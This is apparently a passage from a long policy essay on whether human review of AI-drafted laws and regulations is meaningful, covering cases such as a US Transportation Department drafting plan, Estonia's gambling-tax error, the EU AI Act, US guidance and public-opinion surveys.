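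These cases cannot show how common the problem is, because journalists and academics look hardest at controversial documents. Long before LLMs, careless authors also cited sources they hadn't read, and a false reference doesn't make a report's conclusions false. But reviewers who skipped a two-minute search seem unlikely to have carefully considered what the reports left out. Governments could now have software look up every reference, which would prevent embarrassment but also remove this sign of poor review, so a report with perfect citations may have been reviewed no better than one with invented ones.

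### What did the reviewer change?

The most direct way to tell a meaningful review from a formal one is to compare the text before and after it, which is possible only if someone kept the first draft. The US Transportation Department's policy is to delete generative AI prompts and outputs automatically after seven days, although staff must first move any official records into a proper filing system. In August 2026 the National Archives advised agencies to keep AI material they rely on to make decisions, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. Agencies may discard material that was only a convenience, such as query results that nobody used.

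Deleting unsaved exchanges with Gemini after a week is reasonable for most uses, since officials have always thrown away rough notes. For a regulation, though, someone has to recognise within that week that an exchange matters. An official might ask for three versions of a rule, choose one, and let the unused ones be deleted. Two years later, nobody could find out that Gemini had suggested a safer version.

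An office could keep the AI's first draft, the reviewer's version, and a short reason for each substantive change. If its reviewers approved fifty drafts in a row and changed only the punctuation, the office would have good reason to worry. It would still need to interpret the record carefully, because a good draft may need few changes, and a reviewer who knows that her boss counts them can make trivial ones. Planting known errors in some of the drafts would help the office tell whether reviewers change little because the drafts are good or because they aren't checking carefully.

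The Canadian province of Alberta has reported a more careful approach. Its Whisky Act, which sets the requirements for calling a product "Alberta Whisky", is reportedly the first Canadian legislation with an AI-written first draft. According to Mondaq, officials and legislative counsel remained responsible for reviewing and revising the text and for every approval. The minister in charge, Dale Nally, chose the subject partly because mistakes would be less serious, saying "there's no lives that are going to be lost".

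Alberta avoided most of the pressures in the Transportation plan because its lawyers had only one bill to review, on a narrow subject. That made the bill a sensible first trial, but we can learn little from it about how the same lawyers would handle forty bills, or one on pipeline safety. It is also unclear how much of the AI's text they changed. If they rewrote half of it, that would suggest that they reviewed it seriously and that the AI saved them little work.

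Britain's Consult tool handled far more text, and in 22 hours the experts could have read only a sample of the 50,000 responses. If reading a response and checking its themes took two minutes, they could have covered 660 responses, or about 1.3%. If it took 30 seconds, they could have covered 2,640, or about 5%. The government's figures include the experts' hours but not how many responses they read or how they chose them.

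The choice matters because different samples suit different purposes. The experts could use 660 randomly chosen responses to estimate, to within a few percentage points, the share that Consult had put under the wrong theme. They would be more likely to find a theme that Consult had missed by reading the responses that fitted none of its themes well. They might start with responses from engineers and water companies to find the most damaging technical objections. If many of the responses were copies of the same campaign letter, the experts could have dealt with thousands of them at once, and 22 hours would seem much more adequate.

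Consult is more fairly compared with earlier ways of sorting comments than with an official who reads everything. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports that Cary Coglianese, a regulation scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told a July 2026 panel that contractors for US agencies used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the clippings by hand. Officials relied on that sorting too, and may have checked it less. But the British government hopes that tools like Consult will save 75,000 days of work a year. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that "human eyes and a human brain" must still check the themes. The government will be tempted to cut back on that checking to save more time, especially if the first few checks find nothing wrong.

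### Who benefits from a weak check?

A check that doesn't work may be worse than none, because it reassures people. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say, and both the agency and the company that sold the software can blame that person when something goes wrong.

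If someone objects that Gemini makes mistakes, the Transportation Department could reply that, under its policy, a "qualified and responsible employee" validates Gemini's work. But that reply is weak if the employee has too many drafts each week to review them carefully.

Green proposed *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work. Critics would no longer have to wait for a failure to prove that the oversight was inadequate. The public could then review the agency's justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For the Transportation plan, this would mean testing whether staff can find serious faults in rules drafted by Gemini at the speed Zerzan wanted, before the department issued any of them.

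Much of the research behind Green's first point concerned risk scores and similar predictions rather than legal text. The law students in the Los Angeles experiment caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes, so oversight can work for some legal tasks. This counters Green's claim that people can't do the job, but it supports his proposal, because an agency can find out which tasks those are only by testing.

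The institutional oversight Green proposes can become a formality too. Legislators who vote for bills they haven't read could approve a 300-page justification for an AI tool without reading it. Developers also replace their models often, so an approval could be out of date within months. Green's approach still has an advantage, because a committee would examine one drafting system rather than every draft it produces, and so would have time to do it properly. That advantage depends on requiring the agency to seek approval again whenever it changes the model or greatly increases the number of drafts.

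In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of a complex system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. When the system fails, people blame the nearest operator, even one who had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, lost control within minutes. Much of the public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

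A reviewer of AI-drafted rules could end up in a similar position. She doesn't choose the model, the deadline or the number of drafts, and she may know very little about the model. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues that agencies and courts need at least some information about how a model was trained, but that US procurement rules for commercial AI make it harder to get. But if a bad clause in a rule contributes to a derailment, investigators will find her name on the validation form.

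Unlike the pilots, the reviewer has days rather than minutes and can refuse to sign. If she had the time and authority to check the clause and didn't, she deserves blame, and calling her a crumple zone would be an excuse. Blame can also fall on more senior people, as it did in the humanities grants case. But a minister can answer for a failure in public while the minister's department disciplines the person who signed the form.

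The department could make this less likely by having the manager who sets the deadlines also sign the form and state how many drafts the reviewer handled that month and how many hours she had for each. The manager might sign without reading the draft, but a court or a congressional committee could check those numbers and see whether the reviewer had enough time to do her job.

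## What rules require human control over AI-assisted lawmaking?

The US Transportation Department's policy requires a responsible employee to validate AI results but doesn't explain how. Most other rules on AI-assisted lawmaking are similarly unclear. The rules differ in whom they bind, whether they require disclosure of AI use, and what happens to people who ignore them.

### Guidelines that parliaments are free to ignore

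In July 2024, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports democracy abroad, published what it called the first guidelines for AI in parliaments. Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze (2024) present 40 recommendations by 22 experts from 16 countries in *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*. They write that AI should supplement high-level human thinking rather than replace it, although they expect it to take over some routine work on legal texts. They also recommend independent audits, minimum accuracy levels, and a review of each system by an ethics body of lawmakers, experts and other interested people.

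The recommendations give much less detail on how to review a text. To prevent overreliance on AI, a parliament should encourage critical thinking and regularly survey members and staff about how they see the technology. A survey could show that staff distrust a drafting tool, but not whether they catch its mistakes. Several recommendations, including the one on human autonomy, had not been put into practice by any parliament the group knew of.

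The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) followed with its own guidelines in December 2024. Its *Ethical principles* adds a third form of human control, "in command", to "in the loop" and "on the loop". People in command also oversee a system's wider social, legal and ethical effects, and may ask the public for feedback. The IPU recommends that parliaments write measurable standards for a system's behaviour, test it against them, and produce regular oversight reports. It also says a named official or body should have the power to withdraw a system that fails. *Risks and challenges for parliaments* recommends rules for disclosing AI use in lawmaking and says that experts must validate outputs.

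A parliament that followed all this advice would learn a lot about its tools. But the IPU cannot make any parliament follow it, and withdrawing a system would not stop a member from using a chatbot on her own phone.

Italy's Chamber of Deputies has adopted its own, more practical guidelines. Open's *Il vademecum per i deputati su come usare l'Ai* (2026) reports that they include 18 questions for deputies to ask themselves before, during and after using AI. One is whether the deputy has checked that a summary doesn't neglect exceptions, dissenting opinions or controversial points. This question is useful because omissions are harder to find than mistakes. The guidelines also warn that a summary can mislead through its choice of facts even when every fact is right, and they suggest that each deputy write an office policy on which tasks staff may use AI for and which need closer checks.

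Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content* describes a July draft that also based the level of human oversight on the nature and effects of the text. But the guidelines create no duties beyond existing law. Nobody checks whether deputies have asked themselves the 18 questions, and deputies who trust a chatbot completely are unlikely to ask them.

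### Why staff have stricter rules than members

Since 2024, European Parliament staff have had to disclose when they use AI for their work, according to TechCentral.ie, but members do not have to do so for speeches or amendments. The staff rules may not be strictly binding, since AGI's *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati* (2026) calls them guidelines.

The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, said in November 2026 that people must know where AI is used and that responsibility stays with elected representatives. The administration was then preparing new guidelines that would also cover members. The secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, summarized them in three points. He said people should be open about using AI, never put sensitive material into a public tool, and verify everything before sending it on, because their name is on it.

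The last point gives members a reason to check but no method for doing so. Chiocchetti set a higher standard. He wanted Parliament to vote only on texts that people had written and checked and were willing to defend, so that anyone reading a new EU regulation could trace who decided it. Members fall short of that standard when their amendments cite laws that don't exist.

Binding members is difficult because of *parliamentary autonomy*, a legislature's right to run its own affairs without direction from the government or, for the most part, the courts. The US Constitution lets each chamber of Congress set its own rules, and England's Bill of Rights of 1689 stops courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. Without this protection, a government could hamper its opponents by dictating how they write amendments.

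The European Parliament's secretary-general can instruct the staff who work under him, but not members, who answer to voters and have a free mandate. TechCentral.ie reports that binding rules for members may require a change to the Parliament's Rules of Procedure, which its Committee on Constitutional Affairs would have to consider. Under the EU treaties, such a change needs the votes of a majority of all members, or at least 361 of the 720. A rule adopted this way could carry penalties. The president can already reprimand members or withhold their daily allowance for breaking rules of conduct.

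Members would have a weak case that a disclosure rule infringes their free mandate, because they could still propose and vote as they please after saying how they wrote an amendment. Parliaments already make members declare their financial interests for similar reasons. A ban on using AI for amendments would be harder to defend, since it would mostly hurt members with few staff.

Individual members can also set rules for themselves. The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026) describes a draft policy that Barry Andrews, an Irish member of the European Parliament, wrote with the help of AI and circulated to his party colleagues. It would bar members from using AI to draft speeches in parliament or decide how to vote. It also restricts the use of AI for parliamentary questions and letters to constituents, but allows AI to "assist"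 in drafting both, as well as amendments. An aide could reasonably read this as permitting almost any use, as long as someone reads the output before it is sent.

A 2026 directive in Geneva requires that texts generated only by AI be substantially revised before registration. An official could in principle enforce this at registration by comparing the submitted text with the AI's original and refusing it if it had hardly changed, but she would need access to the original.

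The directive measures changes, which are a rough sign of checking. The word "only" also leaves room for evasion, because a member who wrote the first paragraph herself could argue that AI had not generated the whole text and that the directive therefore didn't apply.

The European Commission, which proposes most EU laws, has rules for the officials who write the first drafts. According to The Brussels Times' *Artificial intelligence*, staff must critically assess the output of publicly available AI models and may never copy it directly into public documents, notably legally binding ones. These rules are stricter than any that apply to members of the European Parliament, and the Commission can enforce them as an employer. But an official could comply with the copying ban by paraphrasing the output, and the rules as worded don't cover models the Commission runs itself.

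### Does the EU AI Act cover drafting laws?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has the most detailed legal standard for human oversight. Article 14 requires companies that develop "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
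- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together, these duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think an effective reviewer needs, including the power to intervene and most of the necessary knowledge. They barely address her motives, and they cover her time only if "support" includes it. Because the duties concern what she is able to do, a system may fully comply with Article 14 even if a reviewer who could reverse any output approves them all.

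None of this helps much with legislation, because drafting laws isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Annex III, which contains the list, has a heading for "administration of justice and democratic processes", but only two kinds of system come under it:

- systems that help courts or other bodies settling disputes to research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular case
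- systems meant to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one

The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, support a narrow reading. Under Recital 61, which is about judges, the final decision must remain a human one. Recital 62 concerns outside interference with the right to vote. A member's vote on a bill is not part of an election or referendum, so a tool that drafts the bill, or even advises her how to vote on it, falls outside both entries.

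Fitsilis and colleagues write that the Act designates some parliamentary applications as high-risk. These can include uses that a parliament shares with other organisations, such as software that screens job applicants, and might include a parliamentary chatbot meant to sway voters in a referendum. The Act does not designate drafting, summarising or sorting amendments as high-risk.

Annex III omits legislative drafting, even though a faulty statute can harm millions of people and a faulty court tool harms only those in one case. One possible justification is that a bill, unlike a judge's research, has to get through public debate and a vote. But this assumes that the debate and the vote involve real scrutiny, and members often vote for bills they haven't read. The EU also has good reason to be wary of telling national parliaments how to work. The Commission can add uses to Annex III within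 its existing headings if they pose a comparable risk, so it could arguably add legislative drafting under "democratic processes" without a new law.

Even for the listed uses, the duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law passed that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Once the duties apply, a company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a large firm, the higher of the two is the limit. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

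Under Article 50 of the Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated. Il Sole 24 Ore says this rule has applied since 2 August 2026. It could cover a minister's online explanation of a new law. Disclosure isn't required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Article 50 doesn't define how thorough the review must be, so if a press officer skims the explanation and approves it, readers may have no sign that they should be careful.

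### Guidance for US agencies

The main general guidance for US federal agencies is M-25-21, a memo the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must also train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, and keep monitoring the results. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

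Rulemaking isn't on the memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so an agency would have to decide whether the general definition covers it. If an agency repealed rules because an AI tool had flagged them, as DOGE planned, the tool's output could well be a principal basis for a binding decision. The answer is less clear when Gemini writes a preamble for a rule that officials have already chosen. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it, but the agency could still argue that the officials' own judgement was the basis for the rule. That argument would be harder to make if none of those officials could explain the preamble.

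The memo also requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The public could learn from the inventory that a department drafts regulatory documents with Gemini, but someone affected by a pipeline safety rule needs to know whether Gemini was used for that rule.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent agency that advises other agencies on procedure, came closer to this in 2023. In *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules*, it recommended that if an algorithmic tool's analysis of old rules influences a new rule, the agency should disclose this and explain how the tool contributed. The recommendation isn't binding, and although the memo is, it is an instruction within the executive branch, so outsiders generally cannot sue to enforce it. They have to rely on the agency's duty to give reasons for a rule, which applies however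 the agency wrote it.

Congress could turn such advice into law, but one bill before it would instead have the government use AI to find redundant and outdated regulations. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio introduced the bill, the *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act*, in 2025. If it passed, agencies would have more AI output to review, so standards for that review would matter more.

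### What disclosure adds, and what it costs

Disclosing the use of AI helps people know what to ask about a text, though it doesn't improve the text itself. A voter can ask who checked a member's amendment, and a company challenging a regulation can ask the agency for the prompts it used. A committee clerk can look up the cited laws before the debate rather than after.

How much a disclosure reveals depends on its wording. "AI-assisted" could mean that a chatbot corrected the spelling or that it wrote the whole bill. The Italian guidelines suggest disclosure when AI has contributed significantly to material for publication, which leaves out trivial uses but lets each deputy decide what is significant. It would be more useful to state that an LLM drafted clauses 4 to 9 and that a named lawyer compared each with the existing Act. Publishing every prompt would reveal more, but members would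 resist it with some justification, because prompts can show what a party is willing to concede in negotiations.

Disclosures are hard to verify because detectors miss some uses of AI. A parliament could help by running an official tool and keeping records of its use. The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* reports that the Parliament is testing a platform, EPGenAI Hub, with models from four companies. But members who use it would have to accept that the administration might see how they work. They could avoid this by using ChatGPT, which will remain available for less sensitive tasks.

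If only some members disclose their use of AI, the labels can mislead. Suppose AI wrote 40 of 100 amendments, and members disclose this for only 20 of them. The other 20 are among the 80 unlabelled amendments, so a quarter of those are also AI-written. If the committee's staff closely check only the labelled amendments, they will miss half of the AI-written ones. The ones they miss may well be worse, since a member who hides her use of AI may also not have checked the result.

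*The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. The effect appeared for professors, analysts and investment funds, among others, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. None of the experiments concerned legislators, but British voters' dislike of AI-written speeches suggests that politicians would face a similar loss of trust. These results suggest that Ramiro Rosário had reason to expect his council to reject the water-meter ordinance if he revealed that AI had written it.

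However, the loss of trust was greater when someone else exposed the use of AI. A member therefore does better to disclose it herself only if she thinks journalists will probably find out. A disclosure rule without any means of detection mainly puts honest members at a disadvantage. Requiring the same short statement with every bill, including those written without AI, might reduce the stigma because having a statement would no longer set anyone apart, but this would still depend on members filling it in truthfully.

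### Testing the review or naming a reviewer

| Rule | Whom it binds | What the reviewer must do | Disclosure | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westminster Foundation and IPU guidelines | Nobody, unless a parliament adopts them | Supervise and validate outputs; the IPU adds system tests and oversight reports | Recommended | No penalty; the IPU recommends a power to withdraw systems |
| Italian Chamber guidelines | Nobody; advice to deputies | Verify content, with the help of 18 questions | Suggested for significant use | No penalty of their own |
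| European Parliament, planned guidelines | Members, but perhaps only as advice | Verify everything | Yes | Undecided; penalties may need a change of rules |
| Geneva directive | People who submit texts for registration | Substantially revise texts generated only by AI | Not part of the revision rule | Refusal to register would be the obvious remedy |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developers and users of high-risk systems, not lawmakers as such | Be competent, trained and able to override the system | Separate duties under Article 50 | Fines, from December 2027 at the earliest |
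| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | For high-impact uses, have training and provide suitable oversight | Yearly inventory of uses | Agency must stop using the system or get a waiver |
| US Transportation Department policy | The department's staff | Validate results used in final action documents | No general public notice for each rule | Internal discipline |

The AI Act and M-25-21 come closest to testing the quality of review. Both address whether the reviewer has the training and authority to do the job, and M-25-21 also requires tests of the system before anyone relies on it. But the Act doesn't cover lawmaking, and an agency can argue that the strict part of M-25-21 doesn't either. The IPU's recommendations would have parliaments that adopted them test the systems they use for lawmaking. The Italian questions describe good checking but don't test whether it happened, and Geneva's directive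 relies on signs of checking in the text.

The European Parliament's three points and the Transportation Department's policy mostly ensure that someone can be held responsible. This is useful because a named person can be questioned, but she could satisfy either rule on paper after only skimming the text. None of the rules in the table requires anyone to measure how many faults reviewers find.

A parliament could test some of this without asking who used AI. Each month, its staff could take a random sample of amendments, look up every law cited in them, and publish the error rate for each political group. A group with a high rate would have to explain it, whether the mistakes came from a chatbot or a person. The test would catch only errors that staff can confirm by looking something up.

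## Can an AI-assisted law be legitimate on other grounds?

Most rules on AI-assisted lawmaking assume that a human must be accountable for a law. But people may have other reasons to obey a law, perhaps because it is unusually well made or because they helped to shape it. Such a reason would refute the claim that legitimacy requires an accountable human only if it still held when no accountable person had reviewed the law and taken responsibility for it.

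### Clearer and more consistent law

Michał Araszkiewicz and Monika Florczak-Wątor, who call AI support for drafters a constitutional imperative, start from the idea that constitutions require good drafting. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, for example, has long held that a state governed by law must write statutes that people can understand. Drafters often fall short because their time and attention are limited. Bar-Siman-Tov describes Araszkiewicz and Florczak-Wątor as arguing that AI can make up for some of these limits and so make lawmaking more legitimate. They mainly have in mind tools that search existing law or detect errors in a draft. By their argument, a parliament would owe citizens an explanation if it could easily remove contradictions from its laws and chose not to.

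The drafting error that cost Estonia about €2 million a month in tax supports them. In December 2025 its parliament amended the gambling tax, intending to cover all remote gambling. The text mentioned games of skill but left out games of chance, so online casinos owed no tax from January. *From Slip-Up to Solution* reports that ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff, committee members and the president's office all missed the omission. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the government, gave Claude and Gemini the law and the amendment and asked whether the texts contained inconsistencies. Both models found the problem immediately. In a few hours, he then built a tool that checks every bill parliament publishes, and officials told him they had used it to correct errors in new bills.

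But a person found the original error. Aivar Kokk, a member of parliament's finance committee, alerted the public broadcaster, according to SoloAzar's *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos Untaxed* (2026). After seeing the news, Ilves tested the models on two texts he knew to be faulty. In December, an official would have seen the same warning among many others, and Ilves admits that some of his tool's "high risk" warnings are very pedantic. The tool also reads only the draft bill, so it doesn't yet compare the bill with existing law, which Ilves did by hand.

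Even a perfect tool could not have determined that the omission was a mistake, since governments sometimes exempt an industry from tax. AI could show that the text was odd, but people had to say what it should have been. Tanel Tein, the member who introduced the amendment, pointed to earlier drafts as evidence that parliament meant to tax all remote gambling, according to ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*.

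The case is also awkward for defenders of human oversight. The bill had passed through many layers of review, and when it went wrong, the finance minister and Tein both blamed officials.

Better drafting can give people a reason to respect a law. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a government which makes contradictory or unintelligible rules fails in a duty to the people it expects to follow them. His critic H. L. A. Hart replied that a government can meet such standards and still do great evil. The segregation statutes of the American South, for example, were mostly clear, and using AI to remove every remaining ambiguity would not have given Black citizens any more say in them.

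### Rule by a better decision-maker

Some people would go further and let AI choose policies as well as edit the text. The Norwegian political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra examined this idea in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He assumed that AI would become better than people at working out policies, since politics involves more data and more distant consequences than anyone can grasp. He considered several objections, including that legitimacy requires participation, that machines are not moral beings, and that government must be transparent and accountable. He concluded that none was decisive, as long as people still set society's direction and basic goals and could take back control.

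With those conditions, Sætra's proposal leaves more to human decision than its title suggests, because elected people would choose the goals and AI would find the means. But most political disputes are about both at once. Suppose a parliament tells an AI system to reduce road deaths without slowing traffic too much, and the system sets a limit of 30 km/h in towns. That limit determines how much travel time is given up to save a life, which the parliament was supposed to decide. The parliament could specify this trade-off in advance, but it would have to do the same for thousands of others, many of which it would notice only after seeing the policy.

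Danaher's objection to algocracy applies here too, since being right does not give anyone authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund answers a would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

It is also unclear which AI system would be the expert. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had models from six families write constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each session, one model played all the members of an assembly, such as an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, who debated and voted. The 40 resulting constitutions shared a core of basic protections, such as fair procedures and a ban on "digital slavery", but their other priorities differed by model family. Half of one family's clauses concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% of another's. Ricaud and Galushko ran only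 a few sessions per family and counted topics without judging which constitution was best. But if real systems differ in this way, whoever picks the model is making a political choice, and citizens will want that person to answer to them.

### More power for elected legislators

Sanders and Schneier give a more democratic reason to welcome AI-written law: it could let legislators make decisions they now leave to the executive. Congress often sets an aim and lets an agency fill in the details, partly because members lack the staff to write detailed law on everything from crop machinery to street lighting. Sanders and Schneier think an AI tool could help a legislator's office as much as several extra staff, for far less money.

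Congress also has more reason to be specific than it used to. US courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference, until the Supreme Court ended it in June 2024. Agencies now depend more on what Congress has spelled out. If Congress itself set the safety limits for e-bike batteries, voters could punish the members who chose those limits.

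This argument depends entirely on legislators making the choices. A member might ask an LLM for limits on every type of battery, receive a table of 60 numbers, and put it in a bill. The decision would then have moved from the agency's engineers to a model, and the member would only have approved the result. The public would also lose the protections that come with a regulation, such as the agency's duty to give reasons.

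Members may not want the extra power. Sanders and Schneier concede that legislators have strong incentives to stay vague and leave hard decisions to someone else, and a better drafting tool doesn't change those incentives. Schneier on Security adds that drafting rarely delays a law, since bargaining over its content takes much longer. Longer and more detailed laws also leave more room for what the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation", small loopholes for special interests that readers may not notice until the law takes effect.

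The executive can use the same technology. McQue reports that the US Department of Education is experimenting with AI-assisted drafting of regulations. Ohio has used AI since 2020 to revise its administrative rules, and its former lieutenant governor claims that this removed 2.2 million words. If the legislature and the executive both write faster, the balance of power between them may hardly change.

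### Letting citizens shape the law

People who had a fair chance to influence a law have some reason to accept it, even if they lost the argument. AI could give many more people that chance. In 2015 Taiwan used a program called Polis in a public discussion about how to regulate Uber. Participants wrote short statements and voted on each other's. The program grouped people who voted alike and picked out statements with support across the groups. The government then drew on the results when writing its rules. Polis relied on fairly simple statistics. An LLM could also translate contributions, summarise long ones, and help people who find writing difficult.

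So far the benefits are mostly hopes. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, lists 13 possible uses of AI in public participation, including a platform where citizens would help identify the main issues for a bill. He thinks the potential of LLMs here remains "largely unrealized", and that most existing platforms offer better surveys but no real discussion. He also observes that experts know much less about judging whether a summary of a political debate reflects every opinion than about judging a translation. Officials who rely on such summaries therefore can't be sure whose views they are hearing. Britain's Consult tool raises the same problem.

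AI also makes it easier to fake participation. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. Most of the fakes were crude by today's standards. An LLM can write each comment differently, in the voice of a pensioner or a shopkeeper, so officials can't simply discard duplicates. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School, told Stokel-Walker that an obvious solution would be to let every citizen say one thing. That would require checking people's identities, which might deter those who fear their employers. It also wouldn't show whether people had thought about the issue or asked a chatbot for an opinion.

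Citizens' assemblies are harder to flood because the organisers choose the members at random. Ireland held one, with 99 citizens and a judge as chair, before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The assembly could only advise, and it recommended changing the constitution. Voters made the decision in the referendum, with about 1.4 million in favour of the change.

Nobody could summon those 1.4 million voters to explain themselves or remove them from office, yet few would say this made the result illegitimate. If an LLM had drafted the amendment, the vote would have counted just as much, provided that voters could find out what the text meant. Referendums are therefore an exception to the necessary version, because the people can adopt a law without an accountable official deciding for them. But people still make the decision in a referendum, and no country could hold one on every statute and regulation.

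### Fixing mistakes afterwards

Another view is that checking a law beforehand matters less if institutions can correct it later. Courts sometimes make such corrections. The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered tax credits to people who bought health insurance through an exchange "established by the State". Many states had let the federal government run their exchange, so on a literal reading their residents did not qualify. Sanders and Schneier write that the four words put the health care of more than 7 million people at risk. In 2015 the Supreme Court read the phrase in the context of the whole act and held that the credits were available in every state.

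The Court reached this result partly by asking what Congress was trying to achieve. If an LLM wrote the text and nobody in Congress had considered the point, judges would have less evidence of what Congress intended. Courts also act only when someone sues. In Estonia, the casinos had no reason to challenge a law that left them untaxed, and judges are generally reluctant to collect a tax that a statute doesn't impose. Parliament had to amend the law, and did so in February 2026 with about €4 million at risk, according to SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026). According to the news site Bulawayo24, the new 5.5% tax applied from 1 March, and the change did not by itself recover the earlier losses.

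A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This guarantees a second decision, made when members can see how the law has worked. Sixteen provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress had passed in days, were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a long debate and two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A scheduled review is milder, because the law continues whatever the review finds. US agencies, for example, must review within ten years any rule that significantly affects many small businesses.

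These measures add to the workload that already makes checking difficult. If a legislature passes 100 laws a year and each expires after five years, it will soon have to consider 100 renewals a year as well as 100 new laws. If AI raises the number of new laws to 200, the number of renewals will eventually double too. Members could easily end up checking renewals as little as they checked the original laws.

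Some careless lawmaking is tolerable because it can be corrected later, particularly when it involves taxes and fees that the state can refund. Later correction does little for someone who went to prison under a badly drafted offence. It also relies on judges or legislators to decide that something has gone wrong, so people still have to make the decision, but at a later stage.

### Machines that check machines

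An AI checker can read every clause of every bill without tiring. Such a checker could catch the error in Sanders and Schneier's example of an insurance bill that repeatedly lists the same types of disaster but once leaves one out. The European Commission (2025) has been developing AI add-ons for LEOS, its software for drafting laws, to improve texts and help drafters. Sometimes only software could cope with the volume of amendments. Bar-Siman-Tov describes a bill in the Italian Senate that attracted millions of them, and notes that generative AI could both produce amendments on that scale and help parliaments deal with them.

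Software could probably do all the checking where the standard is fixed. Confirming that a cross-reference leads to an existing section doesn't require a minister's judgement. But there is no fixed standard for deciding whether a battery law is too hard on small repair shops. If the drafting and checking models give different answers to that question, someone has to choose between them, and using a third model only delays the choice.

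Agreement between models is not very reassuring either, since they may share a weakness. Ricaud and Galushko found that the characters in their assemblies, all played by one model, sometimes lost their separate viewpoints or became too agreeable. Using different models might reduce this problem, although models trained on similar text could still overlook the same thing. Ricaud and Galushko concluded that AI could help people develop new laws but still depended on human legal reasoning.

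### What the public accepts

If citizens were content with AI-made law, insisting on human control might seem undemocratic. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, surveyed people in Britain and Japan in November 2024 and analysed 990 British and 2,117 Japanese responses. Respondents rated their support for "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

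| Average support, from 1 to 5 | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| AI helping members of parliament | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for them | 1.40 | 2.21 |

In Britain, almost half of respondents gave the lowest possible score to AI helping MPs, and nearly four in five gave it to AI replacing them. Japanese respondents were less hostile, but their average scores were also below the midpoint of 3. People who trusted the government were generally more supportive, and people who feared AI were less so.

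Pickering and colleagues conclude that the public regards AI-assisted representation as legitimate, but not the full delegation of decisions to machines. The British figures hardly support the first claim, even though the question described the decisions as "better". The analysis left out people who answered "don't know" to either question. The survey also didn't mention drafting, so respondents may have imagined very different things. Pickering and colleagues expect human oversight and a right of appeal to increase support, but they did not test this.

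An experiment suggests that such opinions depend heavily on what people have just read. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave British participants short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail, and analysed answers from 1,198 of them. They had registered their main predictions in advance. In some descriptions people did the work, and in others AI did it, with benefits such as greater efficiency. A third kind described the same benefits but added a risk: that the state would come to depend on AI, that citizens couldn't challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

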